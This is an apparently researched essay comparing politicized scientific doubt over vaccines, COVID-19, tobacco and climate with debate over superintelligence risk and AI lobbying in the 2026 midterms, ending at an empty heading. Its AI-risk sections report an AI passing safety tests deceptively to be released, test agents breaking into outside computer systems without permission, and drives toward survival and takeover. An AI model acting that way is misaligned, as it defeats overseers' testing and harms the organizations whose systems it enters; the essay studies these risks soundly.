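In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that is the main cause of cervical cancer. Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* reports that dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it for school, and that political opposition blocked the requirement in every state but one. There had been little controversy when most states required the vaccine against hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. While legislators fought over the HPV vaccine, more than 90 percent of young teenagers were vaccinated against hepatitis B. The Cultural Cognition Project points out that the arguments against the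 HPV vaccine applied equally to the hepatitis B vaccine.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute the difference largely to Merck's decisions. The company asked for fast-track approval, which was available only for women because only they were known to face a serious enough risk. This produced a girls-only vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease, and newspapers ran headlines about promiscuity. Merck then paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered schools to require the vaccine. The Texas legislature overturned his order before anyone received a shot under it.

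States normally leave such decisions to public health boards, which attract little political attention. Religious-right groups had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine as long as it was not compulsory. Merck may have hurried because a competitor had a similar vaccine on the way. If Kahan and Landrum are right, a company seeking profit set off the controversy by promoting its product too aggressively, and nobody had to pay to spread doubt about the vaccine.

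Experiments support part of this account. Kahan reports that people gave more credit to information about the HPV vaccine when it suited their cultural outlook, and that signs of conflict between groups widened the divide. In another experiment, described by the Cultural Cognition Project, people who read a message blaming vaccine doubts on hostility to science began to divide along the same lines as they do over climate change. Accusing doubters of opposing science may therefore help turn a medical question into a political one.

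But comparing two vaccines can't prove that Merck's choices were decisive. Kahan and Landrum date the approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, but regulators licensed the first one in 1981, and federal health officials recommended vaccinating all infants in 1991. Doctors therefore had years of experience with the vaccine before states widely required it. Parents of a newborn also have less reason to think about sex than parents of a 12-year-old. Rhode Island is a better test, because its health department added the HPV vaccine to school requirements in 2015 without a legislative vote. Some parents protested, but the requirement survived.

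The quiet route does not protect permanently, either. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the government's outside vaccine advisers. That December, the new panel voted to stop recommending that every newborn be vaccinated against hepatitis B.

### COVID-19

The United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020. In a Pew survey that week, 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the population's health. By July, the figures were 85 and 46 percent. The party gap over climate change took more than a decade to grow that wide.

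Ideology had a more obvious role than industry in politicized skepticism about COVID-19. Closing businesses and requiring masks are unusually direct uses of government power, and a libertarian think tank sponsored the Great Barrington Declaration, an October 2020 statement by scientists who opposed lockdowns. Some of the scientists' objections concerned real harms, such as lost schooling. No single industry could have caused the skepticism. Restaurants, airlines and gyms all lost money when governments closed businesses, but they had no time to build anything like the tobacco industry's research committee, and many of them wanted the virus controlled so that customers would return.

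Party leaders had already taken different positions by then. President Trump repeatedly played down the danger in February and early March, while leading Democrats stressed it. Jon Green and colleagues analyzed tweets about the virus by members of Congress through the end of March 2020, and correctly guessed the author's party for 76 percent of them.

The virus also reached large, mostly Democratic cities first, so Republicans initially had less reason for alarm. But location doesn't explain the whole gap. A study of phone locations that spring, led by Anton Gollwitzer, found that people in counties that had voted for Trump cut their movements and outings less than people elsewhere, even after the researchers adjusted for local infections.

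Canada faced COVID-19 at the same time as the United States, but party made little difference to how seriously Canadians took it. Eric Merkley and colleagues found no members of Parliament from any party who played down the pandemic in its early weeks. This is some of the best evidence that political leaders influence whether skepticism becomes partisan, although Canada differs from the United States in other ways, such as its health system and news media.

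Leaders may find it easier to start a division than to end one. Trump's administration had paid to speed up the development of vaccines, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. That fall, about 90 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans told the health research group KFF that they had received at least one dose.

### Comparing the cases

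The table sets six cases against the conditions. The entries are judgments, and "partly" covers a lot of variation.

| | Tobacco | PFAS | Climate | Ozone | GM food | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms faced large losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| No substitute was ready | Yes | Yes, for many uses | Yes, at first | Yes, until the late 1980s | No | Yes, until vaccines |
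| Harm was delayed or statistical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if real | Partly |
| The remedy offended an ideology | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Party leaders took opposite sides | No | Mostly no | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The threatened party held key evidence | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| **Result:** organized doubt | Yes | Some, but more silence | Yes | Yes, until 1986 | Yes, from critics | Yes, but not from one industry |
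| **Result:** parties split over the facts | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Party leaders took opposite sides in both cases where the parties split over the facts, and in none of the others. A public division between leaders therefore looks necessary for a party split, though a split among voters can also divide the leaders, since politicians follow their voters too. The HPV dispute suggests that other prominent groups can sometimes have the same effect. Perry, a Republican, favored the vaccine, but religious conservatives still opposed the requirement.

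Politicized skepticism requires someone with a motive to resist the remedy, but money and ideology can substitute for each other as that motive. A threatened industry doesn't seem necessary, because no single industry was behind the doubt about COVID-19. Strong ideological opposition doesn't seem necessary either, since profit largely sustained the tobacco campaign for decades. Money and ideology can also substitute for each other in reaching an audience. The cigarette companies had to pay for newspaper space, while a president can get coverage by answering a reporter's question.

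A company that controls the evidence of harm may not need to create public doubt, as was true of DuPont for years with the chemical C8. DuPont did not control measurements of the ozone layer, so it had to argue its case in public, where it could lose.

The lack of a substitute helps to prolong resistance, but whether the threatened firm can sell a substitute seems to matter more than whether one exists. In the 1920s, ethanol and lead could both stop engines from knocking. General Motors could not patent ethanol and promoted leaded gasoline instead. DuPont accepted the loss of CFCs when it expected to profit from their replacements. Firms also influence how soon a substitute is ready, as DuPont did when it stopped funding research into CFC substitutes.

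Delayed or statistical harm is at least partly present in every column, including the ozone case, where doubt did not prevail. It therefore can't explain why these cases differ, but it may still be necessary for skepticism to become politicized. In 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans within weeks. Nobody mounted a lasting campaign to cast doubt on the cause, and Congress passed a stronger drug law the next year.

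These conclusions are tentative because the table has only six cases, while six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways. One clear exception can show that a condition is unnecessary, but a few cases without an exception can't show that it is necessary.

### What the catalogs of industry tactics leave out

Researchers have compared more industries than these, but they have mostly asked how companies create doubt rather than when they do so. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) examined the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its associated scientists. They identified 28 tactics. Five appeared in all five cases: attacking the design of studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing government.

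Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that these five tactics are the most effective and the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured, but neither claim follows from how common the tactics are. A less common tactic can be a much better sign if honest companies rarely use it. Suppose every company that manufactures doubt recruits reputable experts, but so do 90 percent of companies defending a safe product. Finding such experts multiplies the odds of manufactured doubt by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If 80 percent of the companies that manufacture doubt and 10 percent of the honest companies hide damaging evidence, finding hidden evidence multiplies the odds by 8. Goldberg and Vandenberg partly recognize that common tactics can be weak signs, since they warn that honest advocates also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences, and they give more weight to suppressing information.

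Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications about eight sectors, from pharmaceuticals to gambling. They identified 5 broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 specific practices. The broad strategies are to influence which research exists, how people interpret it, how far it spreads, how governments use it and how much people trust the industry. The tobacco industry used all 19 narrower strategies, chemical and manufacturing companies used 18, and the gambling industry used 10.

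These totals probably reflect both how each industry behaved and how closely researchers have examined it, and research on gambling companies is fairly recent. Legg and colleagues caution that a gap in their table means they found no evidence of a strategy, not that the industry never used it. The catalogs do show that the methods extend far beyond tobacco, and they give investigators a list of what to look for.

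The main weakness of both studies is their choice of cases. Goldberg and Vandenberg picked organizations whose campaigns were already well documented, and Legg and colleagues included only publications about industry efforts to influence science. An industry that accepted bad news and changed its product would be unlikely to appear in either study. The studies therefore cannot explain what leads companies to manufacture doubt.

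For example, suppose 100 industries receive evidence that their products cause harm, 90 of them have no substitute for those products, and 30 percent manufacture doubt whether or not they have a substitute. A researcher who studies only the 30 doubt campaigns will find that 27 of those industries, or 90 percent, had no substitute, and may conclude that lacking one led them to manufacture doubt. But 63 of the 70 industries that didn't manufacture doubt had no substitute either, which is also 90 percent. The researcher could discover this only by studying those 70 as well, and historians rarely write books about industries that didn't manufacture doubt.

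The selection also explains why Goldberg and Vandenberg call financial power an essential component of manufactured doubt. All five organizations they studied had money, but cases chosen that way can't show whether doubt also spreads without it. Comparing ozone with climate change, or one vaccine with another, reduces the problem, though these cases are also famous. A stronger study would list every product linked to harm by serious evidence in a given period and record how each maker responded.

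### Conflicts of values in scientific language

*How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) argues that many environmental disputes are really conflicts over values and interests, and that the participants argue about science because it seems more legitimate. In his view, these disputes exist only because people want different things, so more research won't end them.

Sarewitz attributes this to an "excess of objectivity." Nature is so complicated that scientists can produce a huge number of accurate facts about it, and each side can build a respectable case from the ones that fit its values. Both sides can be right, and neither has to distort anything. For example, someone who wants to cut emissions can cite models in which warming brings worse storms, while someone who would rather strengthen buildings can cite research that attributes most of the growth in storm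 damage to people and property moving into dangerous places.

Scientists in different fields also pay attention to different things. In 2001, the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from genetically modified corn had spread into traditional Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, said their laboratory methods were so poor that the paper was worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move between plants, agreed that part of the work was weak but thought the main finding was well supported. Sarewitz notes that people who design crops tend to think about the intended benefits, while ecologists look for unintended effects, so money need not explain the disagreement. Further research did not quickly settle even the factual question. A later study that Snow worked on found no such genes in corn from the same region, and another team afterward reported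 finding some.

Sarewitz compares such disputes with the 2000 presidential election in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes after officials had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted. A panel of statisticians and engineers could have argued for years about what counted as a vote. The courts settled the matter in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. Sarewitz wants environmental disputes to begin the same way, with an open political argument about values. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that science is a poor substitute for that argument because it often restricts the debate to people with credentials.

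This view explains some cases better than a theory of manufactured doubt does. Parents who disagreed about school closures in 2020 often disagreed about how to weigh a child's education against an older person's risk of death, which no study of the virus could have settled. The view also fits the HPV vaccine dispute, where neither side's position on parental authority depended on how well the vaccine worked. It fits the ozone case reasonably well too. Sarewitz attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to simpler science, with one main chemical cause, but also to favorable politics and DuPont's substitutes.

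Sarewitz's view works much less well for tobacco and PFAS. Reynolds's own chemist agreed with the company's critics, so the dispute was not between two equally respectable views of the facts. Sarewitz accepts that some people deliberately manipulate facts, but thinks stopping them would have little effect on the kind of dispute he describes. That may be true when both sides already know the main facts, but workers could not object to C8 when their employer had not told them what it knew.

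Sarewitz is also too pessimistic about what research can settle. In 2004, he cited a mismatch between temperature readings at the Earth's surface and satellite readings of the air above it, which gave climate contrarians a credible argument. The next year, scientists found errors in the satellite record, and correcting them removed most of the mismatch. But Sarewitz had predicted that resolving the mismatch "would not really solve anything," and the gap between Republicans and Democrats on climate change kept growing.

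## Which of these conditions hold for superintelligence

In 2018, the risk analyst Seth Baum asked whether people might use doubt about superintelligence the way the tobacco industry had used doubt that smoking causes cancer, and he found only traces of this. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, which summarizes his paper, some AI researchers seemed to profess doubt to protect their field's reputation and funding, while technology companies showed little more than hints of politicized skepticism. Of 45 projects then trying to build AI with general abilities, only two dismissed the risks.

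Baum still thought organized doubt could work unusually well on this subject. The people who understood the technology best were building it, and many other computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible. Nobody could easily test who was right. Some of the companies also ran the social networks and search engines where people would look for an answer. But he saw that companies might instead voice concern in public to look responsible and avoid regulation.

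### Baum's reasons, eight years later

Baum feared that AI developers would make persuasive skeptics, because they know the technology and would lose from limits on it. He compared the situation to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the scientists who breed tobacco plants. But many AI developers have warned of the risks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, which could let each generation of AI build a more capable one, among the most severe and urgent risks. Twenty-five people can't represent the industry, and Krueger heads a nonprofit that works on such risks. Still, an AI company might struggle to recruit skeptics from among its own researchers.

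University researchers had an older reason for doubt. Early promises about AI came to little, and funders cut their support in the 1970s and 1980s, during the so-called AI winters. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher recalls that the winters left colleagues averse to speculation about the future. Academics remain somewhat more cautious than people in industry, but now find it hard to name a task that AI surely won't master soon. Most of this caution is intellectual skepticism, but some is concern for the field's reputation. That reputation hardly needs protecting while AI is so well funded, though another collapse in funding could revive the concern.

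The uncertainty is as hard to resolve as Baum expected. His companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), describes a disagreement about safety testing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a clever enough AI would behave well during a test so that it would be released. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects a dangerous system to give itself away earlier, while still too weak to deceive anyone. Passing the test doesn't show which of them is right about a particular system, because a safe system and a skilled deceiver would both pass.

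AI companies now have a form of control over the media that Baum did not discuss, because they train the chatbots that people put their questions to. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similar loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, and 88 percent of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. These answers would be very different if the companies had trained their models to deny the risk. But the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, so someone who consulted several chatbots could conclude that experts roughly agree. Kauk suspects that the models mostly repeat what people have written.

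### Companies that give the warnings

Regulation could cost AI companies a great deal. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. If a safety rule delayed a company of that size for six months and cut its sales by a tenth during the delay, it would lose $1 billion in sales, enough to pay for fifty $20 million lobbying campaigns. Investors are also paying for products that don't exist yet, so a ban on superintelligence would threaten far more than current sales. A rule that only required companies to publish test results would cost them little.

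Cigarette makers with this much to lose reassured their customers, but in September 2026, people at the leading AI companies did nearly the opposite. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of recklessly racing to build AI they can't control. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI in line with human values, echoed his concerns and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development on September 12, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* adds that Amodei also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models.

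Some insiders gave higher figures. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who specified no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would mean little because their stated time frames and assumptions differ. They also come from people who chose to speak. When the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading developers, it acknowledged that it had found them through its own contacts and that safety teams were overrepresented.

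The tobacco companies hid what they knew, including what Alan Rodgman concluded about cigarettes while working at R. J. Reynolds. Hubinger posted his estimate of the risk from AI on X, where any customer or legislator could read it. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that he was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he called the risk from today's models low.

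International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports Coxon's claim that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they understate a danger they still admit, which is a milder form of concealment than the cigarette makers practiced. Checking his account would require internal records. Critics also call the warnings marketing, but a company that publicizes a danger is not hiding it, whatever its motive.

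The call for a shared slowdown is more like DuPont's support for a limit on CFCs that also bound its rivals. Coxon worries that an AI company may hesitate to slow down while a competitor could keep going. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate this problem and could stop unilaterally.

Other executives dismiss the danger. In a 2023 essay, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, complained in January 2026 that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories. Both men would lose money if governments limited AI, but nobody has shown that either privately doubts what he says in public. Executives can also change their minds. Baum counted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the skeptics in 2018, but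 in 2023 Schmidt warned that AI could harm or kill a great many people.

### No consensus to deny

Superintelligence differs most from tobacco and climate change in the evidence. When Reynolds denied that smoking causes cancer, doctors had already counted cancer cases among smokers. When Mobil called climate science too uncertain to act on, physicists had known for more than a century that carbon dioxide traps heat. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and no established theory predicts how one would behave. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

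AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues and analyzed 1,580 replies. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was about 18 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

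The spread matters more than the median because it shows that AI researchers don't agree on whether there is a danger at all. In the 2023 round, Kauk reports, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. In 1983, mainstream climate scientists expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, so they agreed that there would be warming, though not on how much.

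*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68 percent of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Researchers also disagree about what should be done. When respondents to the latest survey were asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. A much larger share, 72 percent, supported more safety research.

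### Who answered the survey

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take the 2023 survey because of its "existential-risk" framing.

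In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of that round, the safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. If that were true of the latest round, only about 26 percent of the people invited, instead of 51 percent, would have seen a chance of 10 percent or higher. Christiano himself takes the risk seriously, and in September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

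Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks the bias is much smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she explains that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else, so safety enthusiasts can't have produced that median. She also cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 percent of nonrespondents declined because of their opinions. The 51 percent would fall only to about 46 percent if the same was true in the latest round, all of those people would have answered near zero, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who replied. Researchers disagree widely under either Christiano's assumption or Grace's.

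The sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used. The answers predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

According to Portfolio, only 3 percent of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) named existential risk as their main concern. Karanam, one of the team, suggests in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are not. But someone can see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about a more likely harm. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46 percent about powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace also points out that only 4 percent of the people O'Donovan's team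 contacted replied.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21 percent of the respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like resources and their own survival. Reading such arguments might make people more worried, but the correlation could also arise because worried people are more likely to read them.

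In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and other developers broke into outside organizations' computer systems without permission. This shows that developers can lose control of existing agents, and that an agent may do damage while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. It doesn't show that anyone can build a superintelligence, or that one could kill everyone, so it didn't resolve the dispute either. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity at 10 percent, and considers such incidents 90 percent likely if it will and 60 percent likely if it won't. The incidents should raise that person's estimate to only about 14 percent.

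### What the skeptics argue

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that current language models can lead to superintelligence. They produce text one piece at a time, and he argues that their errors accumulate. If each word has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a mistake that the system can't recover from, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 percent chance of avoiding such mistakes, and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1 percent chance. He also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, which children learn about by watching and touching things. He thinks human-level AI will need to predict what happens in the world in addition to predicting the next word.

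The arithmetic holds only if a system can't correct its own mistakes. Newer systems often can, and the Los Angeles Times reports that AI is answering mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades, which usually takes long chains of correct steps. LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52 percent thought building it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 percent thought current methods were enough.

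LeCun also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would naturally try to take over. He argues that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers can choose a machine's goals and build in limits. Critics reply that a machine could harm people who stood in the way of some other goal, even without seeking power for its own sake. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025 and then started a company to develop the approach he recommends, so he has a financial interest in being right about language models.

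Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on problems like those they were trained on but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He thinks reliable AI will have to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind current AI, was "hitting a wall." AI has improved enormously since then, which counts against him as a forecaster, though systems still make strange mistakes. His doubts about the technology have never led him to oppose regulating it, and in 2023 he told the US Senate that the country needed an agency to regulate AI.

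The linguist Emily Bender thinks that people who fear superintelligence have mistaken fluent text for a mind. In her account, a language model learns which words tend to go together without learning what they mean. She and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of one of them, which works for small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

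She would rather have regulators deal with harms already under way, such as biased automated decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label data. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, takes a similar position. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, treats the promise of general AI as a myth that makes the companies' growth look inevitable and distracts from the question of who benefits.

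A machine doesn't have to understand anything in Bender's sense to be dangerous, because the danger depends on what it can do. Regulators can address both present and future harms. But legislators have limited time, and if they spend a year on the risk of extinction, they may neglect a biased hiring program. Bender and AI Now want stricter limits on AI companies, so they are unlikely allies for a company that wants to avoid regulation, although its lobbyists could still quote them.

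### Does the comparison assume the answer?

These skeptics could fairly object that comparing them to tobacco lobbyists assumes the warnings about superintelligence are right, which is the point in dispute. People remember the tobacco companies' doubt as a scandal because cigarettes do cause cancer. Defenders of saccharin also called the evidence against their product weak, and they turned out to be right.

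Baum avoids this mistake by taking no position on superintelligence and granting that the skeptics may be correct. The objection still limits what the comparison can establish. The history of tobacco can suggest who has a reason to spread doubt about superintelligence and how they might do so, but it can't show that their doubt would do harm, because that depends on how dangerous superintelligence is.

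The lack of consensus doesn't automatically favor the skeptics either. If the goal is to minimize expected losses, someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe should favor restriction if the catastrophe would be more than 9 times as bad as a needless restriction. At a 0.1 percent chance, it would have to be more than 999 times as bad. Many people would say human extinction easily passes both tests. A skeptic can answer that the restriction might not prevent the catastrophe, and that the same arithmetic would justify banning almost anything that someone can imagine ending the world.

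### The six conditions

| Condition | Does it hold for superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| Regulation would cost a few firms a great deal | Holds for strict rules, fails for mild ones |
| No substitute is ready | Unknown |
| The harm is delayed or statistical | Holds, since the harm has not occurred |
| The remedy offends an ideology | Holds |
| Party leaders take opposite sides | Unknown |
| The threatened party holds much of the evidence | Holds for today's most capable systems |

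A handful of developers and their suppliers bear the cost of regulation and can afford a campaign on the scale of the tobacco industry's. But so far, the leaders of two of those developers have called for a slowdown instead.

Whether a substitute for superintelligence exists depends on what narrower AI can do. The companies already sell systems that fall short of superintelligence, and specialized programs can predict the shapes of proteins but do little else. Nobody knows whether such systems could earn most of what superintelligence would, but if they could, developers might give up superintelligence as easily as DuPont gave up CFCs.

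The harm from superintelligence is further from proof than the link between smoking and lung cancer was in 1953, which leaves a lot of room for doubt. Doubt would be hard to sustain if AI first caused a smaller disaster whose cause was as obvious as it was in the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings. But the first disaster might instead be extinction, which would leave nobody to study the cause.

Licensing powerful AI or limiting it by treaty would require governments to supervise private research, which people who oppose regulation on principle are likely to resent. Baum cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs who mostly shared the views of American liberals but opposed government regulation. Other skeptics, such as the AI Now Institute, are instead influenced by an ideological distrust of large companies. Party leaders' positions are still shifting, so it is too early to say whether they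 will take opposite sides as they did on climate change.

AI companies know far more than outsiders do about their most capable systems. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. When two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the conduct of OpenAI's agents in 2026, they did so at OpenAI's invitation. A company could probably keep a worrying test result private for some time, as DuPont did with its evidence on C8. But DuPont had evidence of actual harm to animals and possible harm to workers. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no AI company has comparable evidence about one.

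## Money, parties and public opinion on AI risk in 2026

People at AI companies and their investors funded both sides of a fight over regulation in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, whereas cigarette makers had mostly taken the same side in such fights. During the campaign, the president called the danger from AI a hoax, and pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether they agreed.

### Two networks with opposite aims

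Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

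Public First, which wants stricter rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money went to elections. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

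### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals range from about $51 million to about $117 million, mainly because journalists counted different things. The highest total is the sum of two figures in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit.

| Who counted | What the total covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge, from federal records | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
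| NDTV Profit | More than $63 million by Public First and at least $54 million by Leading the Future | At least $117 million |

The general election probably explains most of the difference between the first two totals. The difference between the second and third is harder to explain. A count limited to House and Senate races would leave out what super PACs spend on staff, polling and state races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Public First's figure is also self-reported.

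Pledges are an even worse guide to spending. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments but finished the campaign with just over $20 million. If it had received the full $140 million and spent only $54 million, it would have had $86 million left.

### What the money won

Of the $50.7 million in Sledge's count, $21.3 million went to a single race, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. (These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's, perhaps because of later filings.)

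Leading the Future defeated Bores, a prominent author of AI regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation. Bores's loss may still have frightened other legislators. But after the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman canceled a second $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit. In October, the network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

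Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (more than $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit) on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

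In the first counts after the election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, as had 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence that its money had influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. A donor who backs 40 candidates, each with a 98 percent chance of winning, should expect about 39 to win even if the donations have no effect.

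Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but that is hard to establish from an election in which Democrats did well almost everywhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes strategists in both parties who think AI and data centers hurt Republicans, but it also mentions that national conditions strongly disfavored the party. Ballot measures give clearer evidence because voters decide on them one issue at a time. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 such measures. But someone may oppose a data center because of its effect on electricity bills without fearing superintelligence.

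Leading the Future may not need to win many races. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents of regulation can block one by holding 41 seats. But donations don't guarantee loyalty. Donalds won his race and backed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

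### Influencers and anonymous accounts

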